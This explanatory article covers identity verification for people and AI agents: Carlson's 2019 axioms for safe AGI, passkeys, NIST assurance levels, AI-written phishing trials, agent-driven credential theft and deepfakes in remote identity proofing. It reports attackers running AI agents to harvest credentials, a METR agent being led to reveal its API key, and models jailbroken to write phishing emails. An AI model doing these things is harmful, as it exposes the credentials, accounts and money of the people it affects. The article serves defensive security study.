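# Multi-factor identity verification for humans and AI agents in AI access control

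## What identity verification does, and the 2019 proposal to secure it for humans and AI

Identity verification means establishing who or what is asking for access before granting it, as when a customer logs in to a bank account or a technician holds a badge to a laboratory door. Many organisations make the check harder to cheat by using *multi-factor authentication*, which requires at least two different kinds of evidence. For people, the kinds are something they know (a password), something they hold (a phone or a security key) and a feature of the body (a fingerprint).

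For most of the history of computing, requests for access came from a person or a fairly simple program that a person had set up. An *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision, fits neither description well. It may need access to log in to services, run code and send messages. AI can also imitate the faces and voices that older checks use to recognise people. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, proposed securing identity for both people and machines with a single combination of multi-factor authentication, public-key cryptography and shared records that nobody can change without being noticed. The proposal is brief and depends on a few premises about what an identity check can establish.

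### Five steps from request to record

Suppose an AI developer allows a small group of staff to run one of its models but allows nobody to copy it. An engineer from that group requests access to the model. A few minutes later, an AI agent also requests access because the engineer has told it to run a batch of tests overnight.

*Identification* is the claim to be a particular party. The engineer types an account name, and the agent presents its own identifier. It is less obvious what the agent's identifier should refer to than what the engineer's should. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which facts an agent's identity has to include, and whether the identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

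*Identity proofing* establishes which real person or organisation an account belongs to, usually once, at enrolment. The personnel office checked the engineer's passport on the first day of work. The agent has no passport, but the company can establish who registered it and who is responsible for it, its *principal*. Proofing the agent therefore requires proofing a person or organisation in the ordinary way.

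*Authentication* checks, at each access, that the party making the request controls the credentials bound to the account. The engineer enters a password and touches a security key; the agent can't touch a security key, but it can use a cryptographic key. Proofing and authentication can fail separately, though people often conflate them. A thief with the engineer's password and security key defeats authentication even if the proofing was sound. An impostor who enrolled with a forged passport will pass authentication because the impostor's credentials are bound to the account.

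*Authorization* is the decision about what an authenticated party may do. The engineer may run the model freely, while the agent might be allowed to run only the test suite, and only until morning. Security engineers try to grant each party only the access its work requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to do that for an agent when no one can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need to take.

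*Accountability* comes afterwards. If someone finds the next day that the model received requests well outside the test suite, the company needs a record of which party sent them and who is responsible for that party. A log line with only the engineer's name would not show whether the engineer or the agent sent them.

Booth and colleagues group their questions for industry under almost the same headings: identification, authentication, authorization, and auditing. They have no heading for proofing, and their closest question to it is about how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can approve what the agent does.

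### Who may use an AI, and what an AI may enter

Access control for AI determines which people and organisations may use an AI system, and which mailboxes, databases or payment systems an AI system may enter. A mistake in the first kind of decision can give a dangerous tool to the wrong person, while a mistake in the second can give an AI system unrestricted access to someone's bank account. The overnight agent involves both kinds of decision because it is an AI requesting access to another AI.

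The NIST draft concerns what AI agents may access. One aim of the project Booth and colleagues describe is for access systems to distinguish agents from people and manage what agents do, with controls ranging from step-by-step human approval to autonomous action. They limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see both the agent and the systems it touches. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although these are the agents a public website needs to identify. Carlson starts instead with restricting dangerous AI technology, but the failures listed in the 2019 paper concern both what agents can access and who can access dangerous AI.

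### Hashes, signatures, certificates and credentials

Nearly every proposal in this field uses the same few cryptographic tools. The simplest is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given fingerprint. If the developer records the hash of the restricted model's file, anyone can later recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed, but a match doesn't show who made the file.

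A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key $sk$, which stays secret, and a public key $pk$, which anyone may have. From a message $m$ (in practice usually from its hash) and the private key, the signer computes

$$s = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$$

and anyone with the public key can run $\text{Verify}(pk, m, s)$, which returns yes only if $s$ came from that private key and $m$ has not changed since. Computing a valid $s$ without $sk$ is infeasible for present computers, provided the scheme is sound.

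In a signature login, the server sends a random number it has never used before, the party requesting access signs it with a private key, and the server verifies the signature against the public key on file. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper gains nothing by recording an old signature and sending it again. Unlike a password, the private key never crosses the network. A successful check shows that someone or something with access to the private key has just signed this number.

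The server still needs a way to establish whose public key it has on file. A *certificate* is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The common format is X.509, and the system of keys, certificates and issuers is called *public-key infrastructure*. To check the engineer's certificate, the server verifies the issuer's signature with an issuer key that an administrator installed beforehand, checks the dates, confirms that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, and has the engineer sign a fresh number as above. The server relies on the issuer having done the proofing properly, and a careless or corrupt issuer can bind any key to any name.

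A *verifiable credential* applies the same idea to claims other than names. An issuer signs a claim about a person or an agent, the holder keeps the signed claim, and others can check the signature without contacting the issuer. For example, a training body might sign a claim that the engineer has completed a safety course, and the developer might sign one that an agent belongs to the testing team and answers to the engineer. In some designs, the holder can reveal one claim and keep the rest private, such as by showing the course certificate without a date of birth.

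### Carlson's eleven axioms

Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Carlson defines as AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas. Carlson was concerned that AGI could harm or eliminate humanity, and that no one had proved it would not. Carlson went through published catalogues of the ways AI could become dangerous, asked what would block each one, and collected the answers until they covered most of the pathways. The results are "axioms" in a loose engineering sense, in that each specifies what a component has to achieve and leaves how it works to be specified at a lower level. Carlson presents the set as apparently necessary and sufficient, without a formal proof, and explains that "ensuring" safety means making a dangerous outcome as improbable as possible.

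In the draft of February 2019 there are eleven:

1. access to AGI technology through market licences;
2. ethics stored on a distributed ledger, where anyone can see them and nobody can alter them;
3. morality, meaning no use of force or fraud, stored likewise;
4. a behaviour control structure with those values at its roots;
5. unique ID codes for hardware and software;
6. "configuration items", which let components check each other's set-up and report or repair faults;
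7. secure identity;
8. smart contracts, which are agreements written as self-executing programs;
9. decentralized applications, which run across a network with no central point of control;
10. an audit trail of component use, kept on a ledger;
11. social ostracism, the refusal of resources to an AI that misbehaves.

A *ledger* here is a record that people can add to but cannot alter unnoticed. A *distributed* ledger, often called a blockchain, is one that many parties keep jointly. Carlson's account of the technology is imprecise in places. Carlson equates public-key encryption with "hash and anti-hash functions", but a hash function has no inverse. Also, signatures rather than encryption let others check who approved an entry.

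The proposal needs identity verification because its first axiom restricts access to AGI technology through licensing. Carlson assumes that malevolent or incompetent people exist and that, without licensing, they can freely obtain the technology, and concludes that malevolent use would then be certain. States already restrict nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Carlson reasons that AGI is at least as dangerous because it would come to control those weapons too. Carlson concedes that licensing may slow research and will deny access to some people whom nobody has reason to exclude. Carlson also prefers market licensing to state licensing, arguing that a central authority is easier to corrupt.

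### The seventh axiom

Axiom 7 is "Secure identity via multi-factor authentication, public-key infrastructure and DLT" (distributed ledger technology). Carlson presents it as following from axiom 1, because restricting a technology requires verifying identities. Carlson says people already accept such checks in areas such as military bases, aircraft, financial systems and health records, and that hardly anyone would object to multi-factor authentication for nuclear launch codes.

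To show that each axiom is needed, Carlson lists what would go wrong without it. Without axiom 7, Carlson predicts that nobody could detect fraudulent access to secured software or hardware, such as launch codes and financial or health accounts. Nobody could detect an AGI impersonating an "authentic moral AGI" (an AI that others have good reason to trust) or a human being either, with examples ranging from the US president and military commanders to journalists, bankers and auditors. The axiom therefore has to keep out human intruders, distinguish AI from people, and distinguish a trustworthy AI from another AI pretending to be it.

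Conventional identity documents depend on a third party, a state or a company, which attackers can hack or bribe and whose documents they can forge. Carlson therefore imagines a version of X.509 in which a distributed ledger replaces the certificate issuer. The certificate keeps its usual contents: version, serial number, signature algorithm, issuing authority, period of validity, the name of the party and that party's public key. The paper gives no protocol for this and does not specify who would examine the engineer's passport, or the agent's origins, before the ledger records the link between a name and a key. Elsewhere Carlson praises certificate expiry dates as a kind of dead man's switch, because an identity lapses unless somebody verifies it again.

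Carlson expects that systems will at first verify people by face, fingerprint, voice and text messages to a phone, and that speech synthesis, video manipulation and methods nobody can yet foresee will then threaten these checks. Carlson's wording leaves unclear whether AGI would be the attacker or would devise new defences, but the second failure Carlson predicts, in which an AGI passes for a human, requires AGI to be the attacker. The paper names no other evidence that people could offer once faces and voices stop being reliable.

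### The journal version and the 2021 sequel

The proposal appeared in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* in July 2019 with axiom 7 unchanged. The journal text, reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, has a twelfth axiom on game theory, meaning the design of incentives that make cooperation and truthful communication worthwhile. It also gives identity a larger role. Carlson suggests that unique component IDs, identity verification and game theory, with a ledger for transparency, may be enough to generate all the other axioms, but grants that proving this may be intractable.

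The journal also published the two anonymous reviews of Carlson's paper. The reviewers ask for clearer objectives, better organisation and fewer first-person sentences. Neither comments on identity verification, so the published reviews do not test axiom 7.

Carlson later described the ledger more cautiously. The 2019 text mostly treats ledgers as "unhackable", though its abstract refers only to reducing the probability of hacking. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, writes of reducing it to "acceptably low odds" and proposes using interactive proofs to test whether an AI's behaviour is safe. In an interactive proof, a weaker party questions a stronger one until the chance of being deceived is as small as the weaker party wants. In a textbook example that Carlson borrows, a colour-blind verifier holds a red wallet and a green one, and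 secretly chooses whether to swap them before each question. A prover who cannot see the difference guesses right half the time, so its chance of passing $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, or about one in a thousand after ten. A system might need to check an AI's identity separately from the safety of its behaviour.

### The argument in four premises

Carlson does not set out the case for axiom 7 as a single argument. The following is a reconstruction from several parts of the 2019 paper:

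1. Some AI technology must be restricted.
2. A restriction works only if the system can tell who is asking.
3. Several authentication factors, public keys and a ledger can together tell who is asking, whether the party is a person or a machine.
4. Whoever passes the check is the one who acts.

If all four premises hold, a system built on axiom 7 can prevent unauthorized users from getting restricted technology through impersonation. The first premise is axiom 1, which is supported by the argument about malevolent users. The second is Carlson's reason for including an identity axiom. The third is axiom 7 itself, which makes several claims that could be true or false independently. The combination of tools might work for people but fail for machines, or two of the three tools might provide nearly all the security.

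The fourth premise appears nowhere in the paper, but the argument needs it because the first three establish only who asked. Suppose the engineer passes every check and then leaves the open session to the agent. The system has correctly identified the engineer, but it can attribute the commands that follow to the engineer only by assuming that the same party is still acting.

Carlson comes closest to the issue in a table of sabotage scenarios. For sabotage by impersonation, where the intruder poses as a programmer, tester or janitor, Carlson prescribes only axiom 7. For sabotage "by someone with access", Carlson prescribes nine other axioms and omits axiom 7. Carlson thus saw that identity checks do not stop a disloyal insider. But that insider is still the person who passed the check, acting on their own intentions. The fourth premise also covers a different case, in which one party passes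 the check and another decides what happens next.

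## Authentication factors and why their independence matters

Multi-factor authentication, the first tool in Carlson's seventh axiom, combines different *authentication factors*: something a person knows, something they hold or a feature of their body. Requiring two kinds helps because a thief normally needs a different method to get each one. Someone who guesses the engineer's password from another country still doesn't have the engineer's phone.

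Two passwords are much weaker than that, because a fake login page can ask for both and software that records keystrokes can capture both. A password plus the name of a first school has the same problem, since the engineer knows both and can be talked into typing them. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of the agency's current standard for government systems, rules out such pairs. When a login combines two separate factors, one has to be a physical object, and the other may be a password or a match to a bodily feature. NIST also doesn't accept a bodily feature as an authenticator by itself. Of the four checks Carlson expected systems to start with (face, fingerprint, voice and text messages to a phone), only the text message involves something the user has.

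### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose that over a year an attacker gets the engineer's password with probability 0.05 and a code on the engineer's phone with probability 0.02. These figures are invented for illustration. If the two events are independent, the attacker gets both with probability

$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

which is fifty times lower than the figure for the password alone.

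Now add one event, such as malicious software on the phone, that exposes both factors at once with probability 0.01. Either that event happens, or (with probability 0.99) it doesn't and the attacker needs two separate successes:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

The account is now eleven times more likely to fall, although neither factor has become easier to steal separately. In general, if $c$ is the probability of the shared event and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the separate ones, then

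$$P = c + (1 - c)\,pq$$

and $P$ can never be lower than $c$. A third factor that an attacker steals separately with probability 0.01 would shrink the product from 0.001 to 0.00001. But if the malicious software exposes the third factor too, the total only falls from 0.011 to 0.010. Halving $c$ instead would bring it down to about 0.006. An organisation will rarely have measured values for any of these numbers, but it can at least list the events that contribute to $c$.

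### Events that expose several factors at once

The simplest way for two factors to fail together is for the user to lose control of one device that handles both. Many people type their password into the same phone that receives the code. *Sound-Proof* (2015), a design that uses ambient sound as evidence that the user's phone is nearby, depends on the attacker not controlling that phone. The paper concedes that if the attacker does control it, any two-factor scheme is only as secure as the password. If the user also types the password on that phone, the password no longer protects the account either.

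A mailbox can also undermine the independence of two factors. Some services email both login codes and password-reset links. Anyone who can read the mailbox can then set a new password and collect the code, so the two factors together protect the account only as well as the mailbox is protected.

Every service needs some form of account recovery because people lose phones and forget passwords. Suppose the AI developer's help desk will register a new phone for anyone who gives the engineer's employee number and date of birth. An attacker who knows both doesn't have to steal the engineer's factors, because the help desk will replace them. Recovery is in effect a second round of identity proofing, often done in a hurry and with less evidence than the first.

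An attacker can also wait until the login is over. Once the engineer has logged in, the website gives the browser a *session cookie*, a random string that the browser sends back with every request so that the engineer doesn't have to log in again. The cookie is normally a *bearer token*, which works for whoever presents it. Someone who copies it from the engineer's computer can continue the engineer's session without presenting any authentication factor. This violates the fourth premise in Carlson's argument, that whoever passes the check is the one who acts.

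### How a fake site relays a one-time code

A one-time code is a short number that works for one login or for a short time. In the version that authenticator apps use, the server and the app share a secret $K$ from enrolment, usually through a square barcode that the user scans. At login, each of them separately computes

$$\text{code} = \text{Truncate}\big(\text{HMAC}(K, \lfloor t/30 \rfloor)\big) \bmod 10^6$$

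where $t$ is the time in seconds, HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as an extra input, and Truncate extracts a whole number from the result. The code changes every 30 seconds. The user types the six digits, and the server compares them with its own. Codes by text message are simpler: the server picks random digits, sends them to the phone and waits for the user to type them back.

Both versions defeat someone who has only a stolen password, and an old code soon stops working. But the code contains no information about where the user is typing it. Suppose the engineer follows a link to a fake copy of the company's login page and enters the password. The fake site passes it to the real one, then prompts the engineer for the code the real site requires and passes that on too. The real site receives a correct password and a fresh code, so it opens a session for the attacker. *Is FIDO2 Passwordless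 Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022) calls this real-time phishing, and notes that a phone prompt asking the user to approve a login can fail in the same way, since people get used to tapping "accept". This deception also adds to $c$, because one mistake by the engineer gives the attacker the password, the code and the session.

### How a passkey login resists the relay

A *passkey* is a private key that a user's device or security key keeps for one particular website. The technical standard, FIDO2, comes from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance and the World Wide Web Consortium, and WebAuthn is the part that browsers and websites use. A passkey login is a signature login with the site's address added:

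1. At enrolment, the engineer's device generates a new key pair for the site. It keeps the private key and sends the site the public key.
2. At login, the server sends a fresh random number, the *challenge*.
3. The browser notes the address of the site it is connected to and looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. The engineer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, which the device checks locally.
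5. The device signs the challenge and the address together.
6. The server verifies the signature with the public key on file, then checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

In the notation for signatures, step 5 computes

$$s = \text{Sign}\big(sk,\; a \,\|\, H(d)\big)$$

where $a$ includes a hash of the site's domain name, $d$ contains the challenge and the full address, $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end.

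A fake site at a look-alike address fails at step 3, because the device has no passkey for that address. Even if faulty software produced a signature, it would cover the wrong address and the real server would reject it at step 6. The attacker can't correct the address afterwards without invalidating the signature. The browser checks the address, so security doesn't depend on the engineer noticing that it is wrong, as it does with a one-time code. A thief who copies the server's database also gains little, because it holds only public keys.

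A passkey can also supply two factors in one step, since the engineer has to hold the device and unlock it. This is convenient, but it again puts both factors on one device. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks that exploit this kind of dependence. In one, a corrupted authenticator generates keys that the attacker already knows. In the other, the attacker tampers with the browser's list of trusted certificate issuers, so the browser accepts a fake site as the genuine address and the relay works. They conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true", which seems right, since both attacks require the attacker to corrupt the user's equipment first.

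*A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) examined 211,026 browser extensions, such as ad blockers and spell checkers. It found that 105,381 had enough permissions to interfere with a passkey login, and 404 of those had more than a million users each. These figures count extensions that could interfere if their makers, or someone who hacked or bought the extensions, chose to, not extensions known to be malicious. In user studies with 80 and 20 participants, the error messages and email notices that the attacks triggered were not enough for participants to detect the attacks. For two of the attacks, logging in without a password was riskier than using a password alone.

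### NIST's three assurance levels

Volume SP 800-63B-4 of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs) so that an agency can match the strength of a login to what it protects.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the user controls the account's authenticators | Basic | High | Very high |
| Factors | One is enough | Two different kinds | Two, one of them a cryptographic key |
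| Resistance to phishing | Not required | Service must offer it as an option | Required |
| Resistance to replay of an old login | Not required | Required | Required |
| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Fresh login | After 30 days | After 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | After 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

The time limits are recommendations, except for the 12-hour limit at AAL3, which NIST makes compulsory. They reduce how long an attacker can use a stolen session, though 12 hours is still more than enough to copy a file. After an hour of inactivity at AAL2, a user can resume the session with just a password or a fingerprint, while AAL3 requires the full login again.

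AAL2 still permits a password with a one-time code, so a login can qualify as "high confidence" and remain open to the relay described above. NIST requires federal agencies to have their staff and contractors use phishing-resistant logins. For members of the public, the service only has to offer a phishing-resistant option.

AAL3 excludes passkeys that synchronise between devices, because their private keys can leave the device. Synchronising makes it much less likely that someone who loses a phone will need account recovery, but it also makes the synchronising account a possible common cause of failure for several factors. For the developer's restricted model, a hardware key that never releases its private key looks like the better choice, provided the developer issues a spare.

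NIST also allows services at every authentication level to consider warning signs such as a login from an unexpected country, but it doesn't count them as a factor. Authentication levels don't grade identity proofing, which another volume of the guidelines covers, so an impostor who enrolled with a forged passport can log in at AAL3.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

*Phishing* means tricking people into giving up credentials or opening something harmful, usually with a message that pretends to come from someone they trust. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to its recipient. In several trials, researchers sent people such messages with harmless links and counted the clicks.

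In 2024 the main question about AI phishing was whether a language model could match a skilled person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people from university circles to four groups. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of its group, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated AI emails 54%, and AI emails that a person could correct 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the three higher rates have margins of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so they are weak evidence that AI and experts perform equally well. The conditions also differed, because the experts sent one email to their whole group, while the AI system searched the web for each recipient and tailored the email to them.

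*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used a far larger sample, 9,129 employees of one university, to compare phishing emails written by GPT-4 with ones written by a communications professional. The AI-written emails got clicks from 12.15% of recipients and the human-written ones from 10.92%. The difference was statistically significant in only one of three scenarios, an offer of eyewear for a solar eclipse. The pretext had a bigger effect than the author. A request that seemed to come from the recipient's own supervisor got clicks from about 21%, whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote it, against under 5% for a job offer from a stranger. Of the 1,052 people who clicked, 463 also typed data into the linked page, which is closer to losing a password than a click is.

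Later work studied other targets at a larger scale. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The study had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so the result can't show that AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

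*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative trial so far. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. The AI system used openly available models on the researchers' own computers. Given only an email address, it searched the web, compiled a profile of the person and wrote a message. Of the 3,310 people sent one of these personalized emails, 10.0% clicked. The click rate for generic emails was 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when people did. A security researcher who had seven minutes per target did much better than the AI, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

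The near-tripling from personalisation is somewhat overstated, because the groups differed in more than the email. Only people with public information online could receive a tailored email, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to a small control sample of people who did have public information. AI-written generic emails got 5.6% to 7.6% in that sample, depending on how much information was available, compared with 6.3% to 12.7% for tailored ones. Personalisation still helped, but hardly at all for people with the most public information.

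The costs differ far more than the click rates. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of the whole AI campaign at about $150, or 45 cents per click. The security researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, or about half an hour of expert work per click. Heiding and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, between 34 minutes of manual work per target and about four cents per AI email. An attacker who wants one particular engineer may therefore still do better by hiring a person, but has little reason to if any of 3,000 employees would do.

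It's less clear how much of this has reached ordinary inboxes. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), and over 890,000 in the third, according to Berladskyy and Aßmuth. The count fell while AI-written text was already cheap to produce, but this is weak evidence against a large effect because the count doesn't show how many people each attack reached or fooled.

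### Credential theft by AI agents

Criminals can also use AI to steal credentials without deceiving anyone. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a group of agents that harvested credentials. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed technical problems as they arose and switched between network addresses. In less than six hours, the campaign exposed thousands of third-party credentials. The traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it would have looked legitimate to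 anyone judging it by its origin.

A person still started the campaign and supplied the instructions, and Google says it has not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. The case comes from incident investigation, so it shows what one attacker managed to do but not how common such campaigns are.

Google also found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. An *API key* is a string that a program presents to use a service, and it usually works for anyone who has it. Using the key doesn't require a phone or fingerprint, so multi-factor authentication for staff doesn't protect it. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026. It also describes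 a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An attacker found an exposed control panel for one of METR's agents, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes is the first case of a criminal using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source tool. This suggests a defect in the program meant to enforce the second factor, and neither account mentions a break in the underlying cryptography.

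AI has thus made it much easier to deceive people and to search for badly protected secrets, and an attacker can now do both to thousands of targets in an afternoon. This raises $p$ in the earlier formula, and it also raises $c$ wherever one deception yields both the password and the code. But no AI system in these trials and incidents produced a valid signature without the private key, and a better-written email does not affect a browser's comparison of two addresses.

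Attackers who face passkeys have good reason to look for a person who can bypass them. If an AI developer gives every engineer a hardware key but lets the help desk register a new one after a phone call, access to its restricted model depends on whether help desk staff can tell who is calling.

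## Proving who a person is when AI can imitate faces, voices and documents

A help desk that recognises people by voice, or by face on a video call, relies on features that AI can now copy, as Carlson predicted in 2019. The best-known case happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. A call to head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the fraud, because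 the fraudsters couldn't have answered the officer's phone.

People are bad at spotting AI-generated faces and voices even when they are looking for them. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 participants judged whether photographs showed real or AI-generated faces and got 48% right, about the same as guessing. A second group, which received training and feedback, got 59% right. Listeners did somewhat better with voices. In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 participants spotted 73% of synthetic recordings. Generators have improved since then, and a help desk employee on a call isn't usually looking for fakes.

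### The four steps of remote identity proofing

Identity proofing is meant to require more evidence than a familiar face. Suppose the AI developer opens its restricted model to a few outside researchers, who apply from home on their phones. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) lists three core parts of a remote identity validation system, which are the first three steps below. The fourth step links the result to an account.

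1. *Document check.* The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence. Software examines its layout and security features, and compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable strip.
2. *Face match.* The applicant takes a selfie. Software turns the selfie and the document photo into two lists of numbers, measures how similar they are and accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine applicants. Voice matching works in the same way, with a stored recording in place of the photo.
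3. *Liveness check.* Software looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a living person instead of a photograph, a mask or a screen. A *passive* check analyses an ordinary selfie, while an *active* one asks the applicant to do something, such as turn their head.
4. *Binding.* The service opens an account in the proven name and registers the applicant's credentials, such as a passkey.

If an impostor passes the first three steps with a researcher's stolen licence, the fourth step links the impostor's passkey to the researcher's name, and the passkey then protects the impostor's access.

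NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a chapter in the enrolment volume of its 2025 guidelines, limits the error rates of identity checks. A face match may accept at most 1 in 10,000 wrong people and reject at most 1 in 100 right ones. Automated document checks may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Fewer than 7% of attacks in which an impostor shows something fake to the camera may succeed. The limit for accepting forged documents is a thousand times the limit for accepting the wrong face, which reflects how much harder it is to judge a plastic card from a photograph.

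### Commercial systems in US government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed independent tests of these products, in two rounds at a facility in Maryland. It anonymised the vendors, though several that did well have since identified themselves.

Document checks did worst. In the first round, DHS tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, but DHS never published the detailed results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven systems in the second round, in 2025, met the minimum standard for both kinds of error, rejecting genuine cards and accepting forgeries. One of the others rejected just 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8%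 of forgeries. Another rejected over 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forged card than a real one.

Face matching performed far better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, and ten met all the minimum standards, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users to their own documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the victim. Only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptably low. A thief with many stolen licences can exploit this weakness by picking the one whose photo looks most like the person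 who will use it.

A false match rate measures how often one person's real face passes for another's. A deepfake of the cardholder imitates the right face, so a good one should match. A more accurate matcher doesn't solve this, so the liveness check has to catch the fake.

Liveness check results varied widely. In the first round, 660 people used the systems and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts, and the worst missed 88%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems in the 2025 round met at least the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of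 genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds.

Genuine applicants have to pass every check, so their chances of rejection accumulate. If the three checks accept 90%, 99% and 85% of genuine applicants and their errors are independent, the whole system accepts

$$0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.85 \approx 0.76$$

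or about three in four. Real combinations can be much worse. DHS evaluated 3,024 ways of combining the tested components, and the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a contractor that sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in results that make testing look necessary. A DHS official also called the error rates "quite large", though, as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports. The median describes arbitrary pairings, and a careful buyer can do better than that.

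Identity checks reject some groups more often than others. In the first DHS round, active liveness checks made errors with 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five complete commercial products on 3,991 people. Two treated all demographic groups about equally, but one of the others wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. NIST now requires that error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25% higher than for the whole population, and forbids services from meeting this rule by setting a different threshold for each group.

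### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a *presentation attack*, the impostor shows a real camera something fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. The camera records the fake normally, often along with traces such as glare or the edge of a sheet of paper. The DHS liveness tests measured resistance to these attacks.

In an *injection attack*, the impostor replaces the camera's signal with video that no camera recorded during the session, so there is no screen glare or paper edge for a liveness check to detect. NIST defines the attack as inserting media between the point of capture and the software or person doing the comparison. It adds that all types of remote proofing are vulnerable in some way, including video interviews with a trained employee. Liveness checks still help, because the injected video has to look like a live person and, for an active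 check, respond to instructions. But a product's low error rate on masks and printouts doesn't show how well it would detect injection.

Injection can also defeat checks that seem independent. An impostor who controls the video signal may be able to use it to present both a forged document and someone else's face, so one successful injection may defeat both checks. This is the shared event $c$ from the arithmetic of authentication factors, occurring here at enrolment.

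### How detectors perform on unfamiliar fakes

Since injected video bypasses the camera, services also use *deepfake detectors*, programs that look for traces of generation or editing in the image itself. A detector learns these traces from examples of real and fake media. Its developers commonly test it on other examples from the same collection, where it tends to score very well. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, explains that these scores are misleading because new generators leave different traces, and compressing, converting or re-recording a video can disguise the old ones.

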